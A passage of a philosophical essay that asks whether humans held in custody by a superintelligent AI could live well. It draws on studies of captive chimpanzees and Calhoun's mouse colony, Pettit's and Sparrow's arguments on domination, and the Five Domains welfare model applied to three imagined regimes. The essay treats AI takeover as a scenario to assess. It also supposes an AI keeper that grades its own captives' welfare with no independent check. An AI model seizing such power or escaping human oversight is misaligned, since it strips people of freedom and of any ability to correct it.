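The other abnormal behaviours followed the expected pattern. Chimpanzees raised without their mothers had 3.18 times the odds of showing at least one of them, compared with those raised by their mothers. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.37 to 7.65. When a behaviour is this common, odds make a difference look larger than probabilities do. The estimated probability was about 38% for a zoo-born female raised by her mother and about 66% for one raised without her.

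This result weakens the argument that captivity itself is the cause, because people can keep chimpanzees without taking infants from their mothers. But more than a third of the animals with the better start still behaved abnormally at least once in two years, and the model left most of the variation between animals unexplained.

Studies of chimpanzees once kept as pets or performers suggest that both early life and present housing affect abnormal behaviour. *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation* followed ten of them at a sanctuary in Spain, and they spent an average of 1.73% of their time on such behaviour. Three that had lived in isolation and reached the sanctuary as adults accounted for about 81% of it, while six of the other seven did almost none. According to *Behavioural Development of Three Former Pet Chimpanzees a Decade after Arrival*, a male that had paced his small cage as a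 pet had stopped pacing ten years after reaching a sanctuary, though one of the two females still scratched and poked herself repeatedly. All these chimpanzees were still captive, so captivity alone does not always cause much abnormal behaviour. But the samples are tiny, and observers who record behaviour at intervals miss some of the brief acts that Birkett's continuous watching caught.

If any of this carries over to people, the clearest lesson is that raising infants away from their parents, as zoos once often did with apes, would probably do lasting harm however well the keeper fed them. Research on children in orphanages supports this. AI custody wouldn't require separating parents and children, and a keeper that left families alone would avoid one of the best-documented causes of abnormal behaviour in captive apes.

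### Why one figure is 100% and the other 64%

Coprophagy explains little of the gap. Every chimpanzee that Birkett watched showed at least two of the abnormal behaviours on her list. Only three of the 40 ate other animals' faeces, so at most three could have reached two through coprophagy alone. At least 37 (93%) therefore did something else abnormal, against 48% in the keepers' survey.

The longer list accounts for some of the difference. Keepers with a form that names six kinds of behaviour may not think to report an animal that fumbles with its nipples or bounces its head. But coprophagy is easy to define, and Birkett still saw it about twice as often as the keepers reported it.

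Jacobson and colleagues' survey of keepers probably missed a fair amount of abnormal behaviour. They argue that their method is more likely to overestimate it than underestimate it, because a single instance in two years was enough to count. But keepers also have to clean enclosures and prepare food, so they don't see everything, and much of what Birkett recorded was brief. Among the chimpanzees that ate their own faeces, the median was five times in 30 hours. That would add up to hundreds of times in two years, but a keeper would have to be watching at the right moment to see it. Keepers were also reporting on animals in their own care, and two of the three researchers worked at Lincoln Park Zoo in Chicago.

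The six zoos may also have been unusual, however carefully the researchers picked them. Chimpanzees seem to copy coprophagy from their groupmates, so forty animals in six groups are probably closer to six independent observations than to forty. The survey covered 26 zoos, so the habits of any one group would affect its results much less. It also included enough chimpanzees raised without their mothers to detect an effect of upbringing that the smaller study could not.

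The observations are better evidence of how much time zoo chimpanzees spend on abnormal behaviour, because keepers answering the survey would tick the same box for a chimpanzee that rocks all day and one that rocked once. The survey is better evidence of what makes one animal more prone to abnormal behaviour than another. Neither study varied the quality of captivity while holding the animals' histories constant, which testing the claim about captivity itself would require.

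Neither chimpanzee study measured distress. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol*, a guide to assessing captive chimpanzees, describes a continuing dispute over whether abnormal behaviour is a sign of present suffering, a way of coping or a habit left over from worse conditions. The studies do support a fairly modest version of the mismatch argument. Many chimpanzees in good zoos still do not behave fully normally, and a minority show severely abnormal behaviour.

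### Calhoun's mouse colony

The best-known evidence that animals fare badly when their needs are provided for comes from mice. John B. Calhoun, an ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, built a series of enclosures that he called universes. In July 1968 he put four pairs of mice into the twenty-fifth. *Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) describes what happened to them.

Calhoun's Universe 25 was a square tank, 2.57 metres on each side, with walls that the mice could climb but not cross. Mesh tunnels on the walls led to nesting boxes with space for 3,840 mice. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, a computer simulation of the colony, reports that the feeders could support about 9,500 mice and the water supply about 6,150. There were no predators, and Calhoun took mice from a healthy breeding colony to keep out epidemics. He also prevented emigration,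 which he listed with hunger, weather, disease and predators among the normal limits on a population.

The first litters arrived after about 100 days. The population then doubled every 55 days until it reached 620 on day 315. Growth slowed sharply after that, and the population peaked at about 2,200. By then dominant males had taken all the good positions near the nesting boxes, and young males that would normally have left had nowhere to go. They gathered on the floor in the middle of the tank, where they were mostly passive but sometimes savaged one another. The males with territories gradually stopped defending them. Mothers became aggressive and wounded their young or drove them out before weaning.

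No mouse born after about day 600 survived. Many of the last generation never courted, fought or raised young. Calhoun called the males among them "the beautiful ones", because they did little except eat, drink, sleep and groom, and their coats had no scars. The colony was ageing and shrinking when he wrote his paper. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, no mice were left by spring 1973.

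People often retell this as proof that comfort destroys a society, and Calhoun somewhat encouraged them. *Escaping the laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2009), a history of his work and its influence, quotes him telling an interviewer, "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind." He described his mouse enclosure as a utopia, with high-rise apartments and a cafeteria that never ran out, and many readers took the story to be about the welfare state. By the early 1970s, the rodent experiments were as familiar to Americans as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, according to an Inside Higher Ed review of Ramsden and Adams's later book, *Rat City*.

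Calhoun's experiment cannot show that comfort harmed the mice, because he did not vary comfort. He had no matching colony that had to work for its food in the same tank, and none that had the same food but ten times the space. The mice had abundant food, but they were also crowded and could not leave. At the peak, each had about 30 square centimetres of floor, roughly two-thirds of a bank card, although they could also use the walls and boxes.

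Calhoun's earlier work suggests that space and layout mattered a great deal. In 1947 he released five pregnant rats into a quarter-acre pen that he thought could hold 5,000. Ramsden and Adams report that the population levelled off at about 150 and never exceeded 200 in the two years he watched it. In later, crowded indoor pens, up to 96% of infants died in some sections. The worst losses came with what he called a behavioural sink, in which rats had become so used to eating in company that they crowded together even when they did not have to. When he changed the feeding arrangements so that rats met less often at meals, no sink formed, but about 80% of infants still died.

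Nobody has convincingly reproduced the collapse of Calhoun's Universe 25. In 1966 Kessler, a doctoral student, reported on mice bred from four strains and kept at extreme densities. The populations stabilised, with few pregnancies and many infant deaths, but the adults stayed in generally good health. Mice that he moved to less crowded quarters bred again. In a 1971 thesis, Hammock described a colony that stopped growing at a low density and stayed there. Neither study copied Calhoun's set-up exactly, so they do not prove him wrong about his own mice, but they do show that abundant food in an enclosed space does not reliably lead to extinction.

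Calhoun's colony might also have failed for reasons unrelated to its social life. He began with eight mice of an inbred laboratory strain, so harmful mutations or a fertility-reducing infection could have spread through the whole population. When he moved some of the last mice out and gave them healthy partners, they still hardly bred. He took this as evidence that crowding had permanently damaged their behaviour, but inherited or infectious sterility would have produced the same result. Giving late-born pups to healthy mothers in another colony would have been a clearer test.

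Research on people has not consistently found the problems that crowding caused in rodents. Ramsden and Adams describe a wave of studies in the 1960s and 1970s that looked for these problems in crowded cities. Some linked density to social problems, others found no link, and a few found that denser places did better. Critics argued that humans can use culture, institutions and technology to live close together, and that blaming crowding drew attention away from poverty. A superintelligence would also have no obvious need to crowd its captives.

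Calhoun's own explanation is more relevant to AI custody than the popular one. He thought the colony failed because it produced many more capable adults than there were social roles for them to fill, and young mice raised in the resulting disorder never learned to court or to care for young. Humans whose keeper did all the important work might also run short of roles. But people, unlike mice, can invent roles, such as chess champion or parish treasurer, and Calhoun did not test in Universe 25 whether adding roles would save the colony.

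Ramsden and Adams describe how Calhoun later tried to get crowded rodents to cooperate by training them and controlling which animals could eat, sleep and live together. He hoped to show that a well-designed environment could let them cope with far greater densities. He was more optimistic about people than his readers were, and thought that population growth had driven human inventiveness. In 1983 the institute decided to end his contract, a year before he expected to complete the work.

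## The case that welfare is the wrong test

Critics of the welfare test argue that even contented captives would be dominated. Data on lifespans and rates of hair plucking cannot refute this objection, because they describe only the captive and not the captive's relationship with the keeper.

### Pettit on domination

The most developed version of the objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy named after the Roman republic. The Romans called a slave's owner a *dominus*, and considered the slave unfree however much leeway the owner allowed. The philosopher Philip Pettit has led the modern revival of this idea.

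Pettit (2026) gives a recent statement of this case in *Domination and Subordination*. He says someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone who can do this more or less at will dominates the choice. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In his view she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

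Pettit allows that dominating a single choice may be only a minor wrong. For him, domination becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for flourishing in a particular society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection for these choices, even if it is imperfect, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

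He also thinks people can be dominated without noticing it. Someone who learns years later that another person could have interfered with her basic liberties will realise she was not fully free at the time. If he is right, humans in a reserve so large and discreetly run that they never noticed their keeper would still be unfree, and no survey of their happiness would reveal it.

Not everyone who shares Pettit's concern would apply it to an AI. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit's paper responds, thinks the main evil is subordination, meaning that one person ranks below another in a social hierarchy. He thinks only natural persons can stand in this relation, and that it would be a category mistake to say an individual ranks below a collective body. By the same reasoning, a human probably could not rank below a machine. Kolodny grants that subjection to an "alien power" may also be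 objectionable, though less obviously. Someone who dislikes having a master mainly because the master is human might therefore mind an AI keeper less.

### Sparrow's argument about a friendly AI

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applied Pettit's theory to Minsky's remark about pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence hope to build a "friendly" one, meaning one that would reliably care about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that friendliness would not be enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

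1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in human choices, because it could defeat any attempt to stop it.
3. It would hold this power at will, because humans could neither overrule it nor remove it.
4. Friendliness would affect how it used the power, but would not take the power away.
5. So humans living under even a friendly superintelligence would not be free.
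6. People should want to be free, so they have strong reason not to build one.

Sparrow compares the friendly AI to a kind owner who lets a pet roam freely around the house. The pet can still play only as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow considers several ways around this conclusion, including an AI that interferes only when this serves people's interests, but he replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI might also ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks this is closer to what freedom requires, since a legitimate government also has to listen to its citizens. But citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening, and humans could not do the same to a superintelligence.

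Engineers might instead design the AI so that it could never want to act against human interests. Sparrow accepts that this could preserve freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong. He adds that an AI with such limits might not count as a genuine agent. This objection is weaker, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

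Sparrow also predicts that humans would flatter the AI, much as dogs work to please their owners, and might live in fear that their luck would run out. Evidence about how captives behave and feel could support or weaken this prediction. People who trusted their keeper, or had never known another life, might not be afraid. But his main argument does not depend on the prediction, because a captive without fear would be just as much in the keeper's power.

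Humans in AI custody by definition have no power over their keeper, so on Pettit's account the keeper dominates them however well it treats them. Sparrow is right about that much. It is more doubtful that power takes away freedom even when the keeper never uses it, and that this loss would outweigh everything a good keeper could provide.

### The comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply in the same journal, *AI & Society*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would always know the best action and nothing irrational would keep it from acting accordingly.

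Luck then applies each of Sparrow's reasons to God. God could interfere in human choices, and people could not overrule or overthrow God, or look God in the eye as equals. God's goodness would not remove this power, just as friendliness would not remove the AI's. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who want there to be a God, including those who do not believe in one.

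The comparison will not trouble everyone. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that many other people shared his problem with cosmic authority. A religious reader might answer that a perfectly good God has no whims, while an AI that engineers intended to be friendly might not be. That is a sensible reason to trust God more than an AI, but Sparrow cannot use it, because he thinks even guaranteed benevolence would be "cold comfort". Luck's comparison therefore seems sound, though it shows only that Sparrow's argument has a consequence many people would dislike.

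### Whether the loss of freedom would be bad

Luck also argues that people should not want complete freedom. He imagines a future where humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy or enslave every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one version their superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and the plan succeeds. In the other it can, and it stops them. The second future is better overall, although humans in it live under a power they do not control. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something is ready to interfere when that is right.

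Luck supports this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument about parents. Parents have much unchecked power over their children, and taking it all away would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care. So she thinks parents should minimise their domination of their children rather than eliminate it. Luck recognises that adults do not need care in the way children do, and he uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

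These examples show that other things can matter more than freedom from domination, but not that losing it is harmless. Children normally outgrow their dependence, while AI custody might never end. The aliens in Luck's story need protection from humans, but a keeper that decided where peaceful people lived would need some other justification. Luck's defence also covers only a keeper that interferes for the right reasons, and he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would do so.

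### Whether unused power takes away freedom

Other philosophers reject Pettit's account of freedom in favor of the older "negative" view, on which people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Pettit's standard objection is the lucky slave, whose kindly owner never interferes. On the negative view, this slave seems to be free, which is absurd.

Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, describes Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's reply that the slave is unfree because the owner would probably interfere if the slave stopped being subservient. Goldwater thinks they concede too much to Pettit. A prison wall restricts a prisoner who sits still all day as much as one who pushes against it, and a law restricts people who never break it. In the same way, he argues, slavery itself interferes with the slave, whatever the owner's mood.

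Under both replies, the details of custody matter. Humans fenced into a preserve would be unfree on any of these accounts. If the keeper instead let people live where they liked, as in Banks's Culture, and would almost certainly never interfere, Pettit would still call them unfree, but on Carter and Kramer's view they might have lost very little freedom.

Captives might also approve of the keeper's power. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, presents Pettit with a dilemma that he could escape by conceding that domination does not limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. On that view, contented humans who thought their keeper was good for them could be free. But captivity itself may have taught them to think so.

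In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) takes the middle position that domination makes people's freedom less valuable without reducing how much of it they have. For someone deciding whether to accept a kind keeper, this view may have much the same implications as Pettit's.

### The same dispute about zoo animals

Jamieson argues in *Against Zoos* (1985) that there is a moral presumption against keeping wild animals captive, because zoos deprive them of liberty and prevent them from gathering their own food and forming their own social groups. Benefits could outweigh this presumption only if they were important enough and could not be obtained any other way. Jamieson considers amusement, education, research and conservation, and concludes that they do not justify zoos.

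This argument relies partly on what captivity does to animals' lives. In a later essay, which Browning and Veit quote, Jamieson tries to argue without relying on those effects. He asks readers to imagine an animal whose quality of life would be at least as good in a zoo as in the wild, and whose captivity would bring no other benefits. He believes most people would still prefer the animal to be free.

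He may be right, but people may find it hard to imagine a zoo without the usual harms. Even if they can, the example only shows that they would choose freedom when everything else was equal, not how much welfare they would give up for it.

Lori Gruen goes further in *The Ethics of Captivity*, a 2011 National Humanities Center essay. She thinks a good life includes directing one's own pursuit of what is good, so a captive loses something even when its keeper satisfies all its desires. She applies this to animals as well as people. Cochrane thinks an interest in liberty for its own sake requires the ability to form and revise a plan of life, but for Gruen it is enough that animals make choices, adapt, and store food or tools for later.

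She also thinks captivity can violate an animal's dignity without making it suffer. One of her examples is a bear at the Moscow Circus that had to walk on its hind legs in a frilly apron and push a toy pram. Valerie Tiberius, another philosopher, points out in a comment on the essay that many dogs seem to enjoy learning silly tricks. That makes it hard to say whether the indignity depends on the animal's preferences, its nature or the attitude of the people watching.

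Another commenter, Stephen Blatti, suggests that captivity requires both a captor and the possibility of freedom, which is why people are not captives of the Earth. Gruen largely agrees. Humans who could never escape a superintelligence would still count as captives, because their keeper could choose to release them.

Browning and Veit ask a narrower question, whether freedom is good for the animals from their own point of view. They define welfare by how an animal feels, so freedom matters if the animal enjoys it or if it leads to other things the animal enjoys. Zoos can provide some freedom by letting animals make choices. Browning and Veit suspect that few animals have a concept of freedom that would let them want it for its own sake.

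They do not claim that welfare settles the moral question, and they write that people might still think it wrong to keep captive animals even if the animals fared well. Their disagreement with Gruen is smaller than it first appears, because she asks what people owe to animals and they ask how the animals feel. Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?* argues that if freedom has value of its own for animals, an ethical judgement based only on their welfare is incomplete.

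Browning and Veit find the case that freedom is valuable in itself more convincing for humans than for other animals. They cite Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*, in which aliens kidnap a human couple and put them on display. The aliens give the couple a large stock portfolio to manage, supposedly for their return to Earth, and the couple enjoy it and celebrate their successes. Most people feel that something is wrong with this life, but Browning and Veit are not sure that the problem is the couple's welfare.

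Part of this disagreement is about what "welfare" means. Tiberius cites the philosopher L. W. Sumner's theory that satisfaction with one's life counts as well-being only if it is informed and autonomous. By that standard the couple are doing badly, because the aliens have deceived them. Someone who accepts Sumner's theory can keep welfare as the test, but cannot rely on measures of mood and health alone.

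### Custody compared with extinction

If Sparrow is right about domination, good welfare scores could not show that AI custody was acceptable, because a keeper could improve its captives' health and mood without giving up any power over them. To meet his objection, the keeper would have to let them overrule or remove it, and then they would no longer be in custody.

Welfare would still matter to people who could not leave. Gruen accepts that some captives cannot go free, such as animals born in captivity that would die if released, and thinks their keepers should protect as much of their dignity as possible.

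It would also affect how custody compares with extinction. Jamieson asks whether it is better for mountain gorillas to live in artificial environments than never to be born. He objects that environmentalists who would save the species no matter what happens to individual gorillas are "sacrificing the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla". Deciding whether a particular gorilla's life is worth living requires knowing what that life is like.

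If people born into AI custody were healthy and enjoyed their lives, it would be hard to argue that they should never have existed, even though the AI dominated them. If they lived in chronic distress, it would be much less clear whether they should have existed. People already alive when the AI took over would have more at stake, since for them extinction would mean death.

Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But he is writing for people who can still decide whether to build a superintelligence, and so can compare custody with a future without one. Good welfare in custody counts for less in that comparison, because people can also live well without a keeper. Luck illustrates this with a flight that will at worst crash and at best be hijacked, with everyone surviving after a few traumatic days. Nobody would need to know the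 odds to refuse to board. Passengers already in the air would still prefer the hijacking, and would care a good deal about how the hijackers treated them.

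## What counts as faring well: the Five Domains model applied to people

People who think good care is enough often judge captives' welfare by a different standard from people who think captivity harms animals regardless of care. According to *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools*, a 2025 review, researchers still have no common understanding of animal welfare after nearly sixty years of work.

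### Health, feelings and natural living

In 1997 the animal welfare scientist David Fraser and three colleagues sorted competing ideas of animal welfare into three groups: health and functioning, affective states (how the animal feels) and natural living (whether it can live as its species evolved to).

These conceptions can lead to different judgments about the same animal's welfare. A bare pen that staff can hose down protects a pig from infection and injury, so the pig may be faring well by the standard of health. But it is probably frustrated because it can't root or explore, and its life is unlike a wild boar's.

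Many studies of zoos each bear mainly on one conception of welfare. Comparisons of zoo and wild lifespans measure functioning. Birkett and Newton-Fisher's study of zoo chimpanzees, which took wild behaviour as its standard, is closer to a test of natural living. So a zoo director who cites long lives and a critic who cites hair plucking can both be right.

Natural living is the hardest conception of welfare to apply to people. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, point out that domestication has changed some animals so much that there may no longer be a normal way for their species to behave. Humans have changed their way of life at least as much. Most of them live in towns and eat farmed food, so an ordinary life in Lisbon would fail a strict test of natural living, as would life in AI custody.

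Supporters of the three conceptions competed in the 1980s and 1990s. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices*, a 2025 review, describes how the health and feelings camps then largely merged, as researchers came to see feelings as products of the body's functioning. The Five Domains model is the best-known result of that merger. Natural living remained a benchmark for identifying what captivity prevents, although its supporters had rarely mentioned the hardships of the wild.

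### From freedoms to domains

An earlier framework, the Five Freedoms, grew out of the Brambell committee's report on British farming. According to *How Can We Assess Positive Welfare in Ruminants?*, the Farm Animal Welfare Council, a government advisory body, formalised it in 1979. Wolfensohn and colleagues list them as freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain, injury and disease, and from fear and distress, and freedom to express normal behaviour.

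The Freedoms strongly influenced law and farm inspection, but no keeper can fully deliver them. Thirst makes an animal drink and pain makes it pull away from injury, so an animal that never felt either would soon die. A keeper can only keep such feelings mild. The Freedoms are also mostly about avoiding bad things, so an animal that never suffered but enjoyed very little could have nearly all of them. *Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) reports that John Webster, who originated the Freedoms, has since replaced the freedom to show natural behaviour with "freedom of choice".

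David Mellor and C. S. W. Reid devised the Five Domains model in 1994 for the narrower purpose of judging how much experiments, teaching and testing harmed the animals involved. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) explains that assessors had until then looked mainly at the procedure itself, such as an operation, and neglected the rest of the animal's circumstances. New Zealand has required assessments based on the model for such work since 1997. At least 56 organisations have now adopted it, including the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums.

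The model divides an animal's life into five domains:

- Nutrition covers how much food and water the animal gets, and their quality and variety.
- Physical environment covers space, flooring, temperature, air, noise and light.
- Health covers injury, disease and physical fitness.
- Behavioural interactions covers what the animal can do in its surroundings, with other animals and with humans.
- Mental state covers the animal's overall experience, which assessors infer from the other four.

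Nutrition, physical environment and health mostly cause feelings that help an animal survive, such as hunger, breathlessness and pain. These feelings push the animal to act and usually fade once it has fixed the problem. Behavioural interactions cause feelings about the animal's situation, such as loneliness, boredom and fear, or interest, confidence and a sense of being in control.

An assessor observes the animal and its surroundings, infers the animal's condition, and then infers what the animal is probably feeling. An empty water trough shows only that the animal may be thirsty. If the animal is also searching for water, or its skin flattens slowly after a pinch, the assessor can infer that it is thirsty. Pacing in a bare enclosure may suggest that the animal has too little opportunity to act on its own motives, although researchers dispute how much such stereotypic behaviour reveals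 about present suffering.

The 1994 version listed only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear, pain and a catch-all, "distress". Mellor and Reid kept the list short because many animal scientists did not yet accept feelings as a legitimate subject of study. Later versions added others, including boredom and helplessness, and those from 2015 onward fully included positive feelings.

### Keepers, and the two scales

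The 2020 revision renamed the behaviour domain "behavioural interactions" and gave humans their own category within it. Mellor and colleagues write that the attitudes, voice, skill and handling of people such as zookeepers, vets and pet owners affect an animal's feelings. A keeper can frighten an animal just by coming near, or calm it during a frightening event. People can also harm animals unintentionally, as when a dog strongly bonded to its owner becomes anxious whenever the owner leaves.

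For humans in AI custody, the AI would be the most important entry in this category. Two keepers could provide identical food and housing, but one might patiently explain its decisions while the other issued unpredictable orders. Assessors would have to count that difference as part of the captives' welfare.

The model has separate scales for harm and benefit. The harm scale grades how far something compromises welfare, based on how intense the bad feelings are and how long they last. It runs from A (no compromise) through B (low and tolerable), C and D (intermediate) to E (very severe). The benefit scale grades how far something enhances welfare, from 0 through + and ++ to +++. Mellor and colleagues adapted it from a scheme for laying hens by Edgar, Mullan and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a ‘Good Life’ for Farm Animals*.

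An assessor must establish that the animal has an opportunity to do something rewarding, uses it, and probably enjoys it before giving any plus. A person would therefore get no plus for having a piano they never play.

Because the scales are separate, a life can contain little suffering and little pleasure. *Positive Welfare and the Like* argues that a lack of opportunity may cause no suffering and still deny an animal good experiences. The European Food Safety Authority recommends three square metres per dairy calf to prevent problems with resting, but twenty to allow full play. Giving pigs 20 grams of straw a day reduced tail-biting, but the time they spent rooting in straw kept rising until they had about 250 grams. A farmer who stopped at 20 grams would reduce tail-biting but leave the pigs wanting to root much more.

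### Positive welfare

The calf and pig figures come from Rault, Bateson and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare*. The twenty researchers, all at European institutions, completed a survey, met for two days and voted on a definition. They agreed that an animal has positive welfare when it flourishes, both by having mostly positive mental states and by developing competence and resilience. As well as good health and relief from suffering, the animal needs rewarding experiences, including choices and chances to pursue and achieve goals.

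Competence here means the skills to deal with challenges and use opportunities, which animals gain by exploring, playing and making decisions. Resilience is the capacity to withstand or recover from disturbance. A keeper that removed every difficulty from its captives' lives could leave them comfortable but prevent them from developing much competence or resilience. Rault and colleagues admit that nobody has a clear method for measuring flourishing, even in people.

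Littlewood and colleagues made a similar idea more concrete in 2023. They treat the behavioural domain as an assessment of agency, an animal's capacity to act voluntarily towards goals it is motivated to pursue, and they look for choice, control and challenge. Choice requires options that fit what the animal wants to do. Control means its choices reliably bring the results it is after. Challenge means tasks hard enough to learn from but not so hard that they cause frustration or anxiety.

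In the 2026 paper, which shares only one author with the 2023 paper, Littlewood and colleagues revise the Five Provisions, a companion guide for animal caretakers. They rename the provision "Appropriate Behaviour" as "Appropriate Choices" and add that options with the same consequences are not genuine choices. They argue that good care is necessary for good welfare but does not guarantee it. They would probably accept that good care can be enough only if it includes genuine choices and the animals do well.

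Another of their provisions is consistent care throughout an animal's life, from everyone who handles it. Zoos struggle to provide this because staff leave and animals move between institutions. A single AI keeper might do so easily.

### Three imagined regimes

The model's authors designed it for other animals, but it can help to show what matters in AI custody. Consider three regimes, each run by a competent keeper that wants its captives to be well:

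- Idle confinement: people live together in comfortable buildings that they cannot leave. Meals arrive and doctors are always available, but there is nothing much to do.
- The managed reserve: people live in a large territory with towns, forests, workshops and theatres. The keeper decides where each person lives, what work they do, whom they spend time with and how they fill the day.
- The responsive reserve: the territory is the same, but people make those decisions themselves, and the keeper changes its arrangements when they ask. It keeps the power to overrule them.

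The grades in this table are illustrative. Nobody has observed such regimes, and another assessor could reasonably give different grades.

| Domain | Idle confinement | Managed reserve | Responsive reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | A, +++ | A, +++ | A, +++ |
| Physical environment | B, + | A, +++ | A, +++ |
| Health | B, + | A, +++ | A, +++ |
| Behavioural interactions | D, + | C, + | B, +++ |
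| Mental state (inferred) | Comfort, boredom, helplessness | Comfort, some interest, frustration | Interest, engagement, a sense of control, some unease |

Nutrition gets the best grades everywhere because the food is plentiful, varied and good. The physical environment is slightly worse in idle confinement, where the rooms are warm, clean and quiet but never change. Under the model, a lack of natural variation can cause discomfort. On the reserves, people can also enjoy sunshine, weather and open country.

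Health on the reserves receives an A, assuming the keeper's medicine can prevent almost all pain. People in idle confinement have the same doctors, but they have little reason to move, so they lose muscle and fitness, which assessors count as part of health.

Behavioural interactions produce the widest differences. People in idle confinement have one another's company, which rates a plus, but almost nothing to explore, make or decide. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2023 paper, animals restricted in this way may at first feel frustration and fear, and later boredom, depression and helplessness. A grade of D seems right for a condition that lasts for life, with E kept for worse conditions such as solitary confinement.

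The managed reserve offers far more, and people can enjoy things they did not choose, which justifies a plus. Mellor and colleagues give the example of grazing animals that enjoy a variety of feeds brought to them indoors. The grade is a C because someone who longs to farm, but whom the keeper has assigned to pottery, will be frustrated every working day, and nothing she does will change it.

She can become a farmer on the responsive reserve, and she can fail at it, which gives her the challenge that Littlewood and colleagues look for, along with choice and control. The reserve gets a B instead of an A because some people would still resent the boundary or worry that the keeper might change its mind.

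These keepers would find it fairly easy to satisfy the bodily domains, so people's welfare would depend mostly on the behavioural one. This is partly because the example assumes competent and willing keepers, and a careless one could fail at nutrition. But even perfect bodily care might not produce a good life. Littlewood and colleagues note that the pleasure of relieving a bodily need, such as drinking when thirsty, is brief and unlikely to make welfare good over the long term. Hunger and pain matter most while they are severe, because they crowd out everything else. To someone who is starving, the food in idle confinement might well matter more than the boredom.

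The grade for the managed reserve is the most doubtful. Monks and soldiers live by other people's timetables and many are content, though most monks and many soldiers chose that life. People born on the reserve might not expect anything else. To settle the grade, an assessor would need to see whether people used the workshops, slept well and kept asking for different work. Ranking the managed reserve below the responsive one also assumes that control affects how people feel. Most experiments comparing choice with no choice in animals favour choice, but according to the 2026 paper they are few and cover a narrow range of species.

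### Who decides what a captive feels

Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, make the fullest criticism of grading welfare in this way. They accept that welfare depends on feelings. But nobody can measure feelings directly, so researchers who use the model usually ask a panel of experts or interested parties to assign grades. Few published studies report how they chose the panel, and Hampton and colleagues found none that tested whether a second panel would give the same grades.

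They write that, in the worst case, an assessment may amount to the opinion of the loudest panel member, expressed as a number. They include some of their own earlier papers among those that misused the model or failed to state its limits. They object to using the model to score and rank, but still consider it very useful for thinking about welfare and a clear improvement on the Five Freedoms.

The model's defenders reply that they never claimed to measure feelings. *Translating Ethical Principles* describes assessors as cautiously inferring them from behaviour and neuroscience. Littlewood and colleagues (2026) add that every assessment method combining several kinds of evidence has trouble confirming such inferences. They argue that researchers can largely address the concerns by reporting their process, evidence and confidence.

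That answers the concern about inference reasonably well, but it is weaker on repeatability, because a careful report can explain how a panel reached its grades without showing that another panel would agree. Researchers could test agreement fairly easily by giving two panels the same case.

Assessors could ask people how they felt, but in AI custody the assessor might be the keeper itself. Hampton and colleagues worry that zoo employees on a panel may favour the way their zoo already does things. An AI grading the welfare of its own captives would have the same conflict of interest, but it would be the only assessor, and nobody independent could check its grades.

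### Grades without a common unit

The grades rank outcomes but don't measure the distance between them. The model gives no way to tell whether D is twice as bad as C, or how much boredom it takes to outweigh a healthy heart. Hampton and colleagues complain that researchers often reach overall conclusions anyway, without explaining how they weighted the domains.

Mellor and colleagues, who developed the model, agree that nobody can justify an overall score. They rejected numerical grading from the start because it would imply more precision than anyone can achieve, and they say that assessors cannot determine the relative impact of different feelings. They do add up points for the frequency, variety, duration and form of friendly human contact, but only as a guide to changes within one situation. *Translating Ethical Principles* rejects even the idea that good periods in an animal's life can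 measurably compensate for bad ones.

It recommends dealing with each problem separately, using a worksheet that sorts problems by urgency. Urgent problems need attention immediately, serious ones within three days, pressing ones within three weeks and others within three months. This advice is sensible if the keeper has already decided to keep the animal.

But it leaves a gap in the theory. The 2026 provisions aim for a life where positive experiences predominate, and the consensus definition also requires mostly positive mental states. Nobody can judge whether a life meets either standard without weighing positive experiences against negative ones. Rough judgements may be good enough for extreme cases, such as an animal in constant pain, but not for a captive who is healthy, well fed and bored.

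The imagined regimes are easy to rank because the responsive reserve does at least as well as the others in every domain. Most real comparisons are harder. For example, idle confinement does better on nutrition and health than the life of a poor farmer who has untreated back pain and sometimes goes hungry, but the farmer does better on behavioural interactions because she runs her own farm among friends. The model gives no way to decide which life is better overall. Comparing a zoo animal with a wild one raises the same difficulty.

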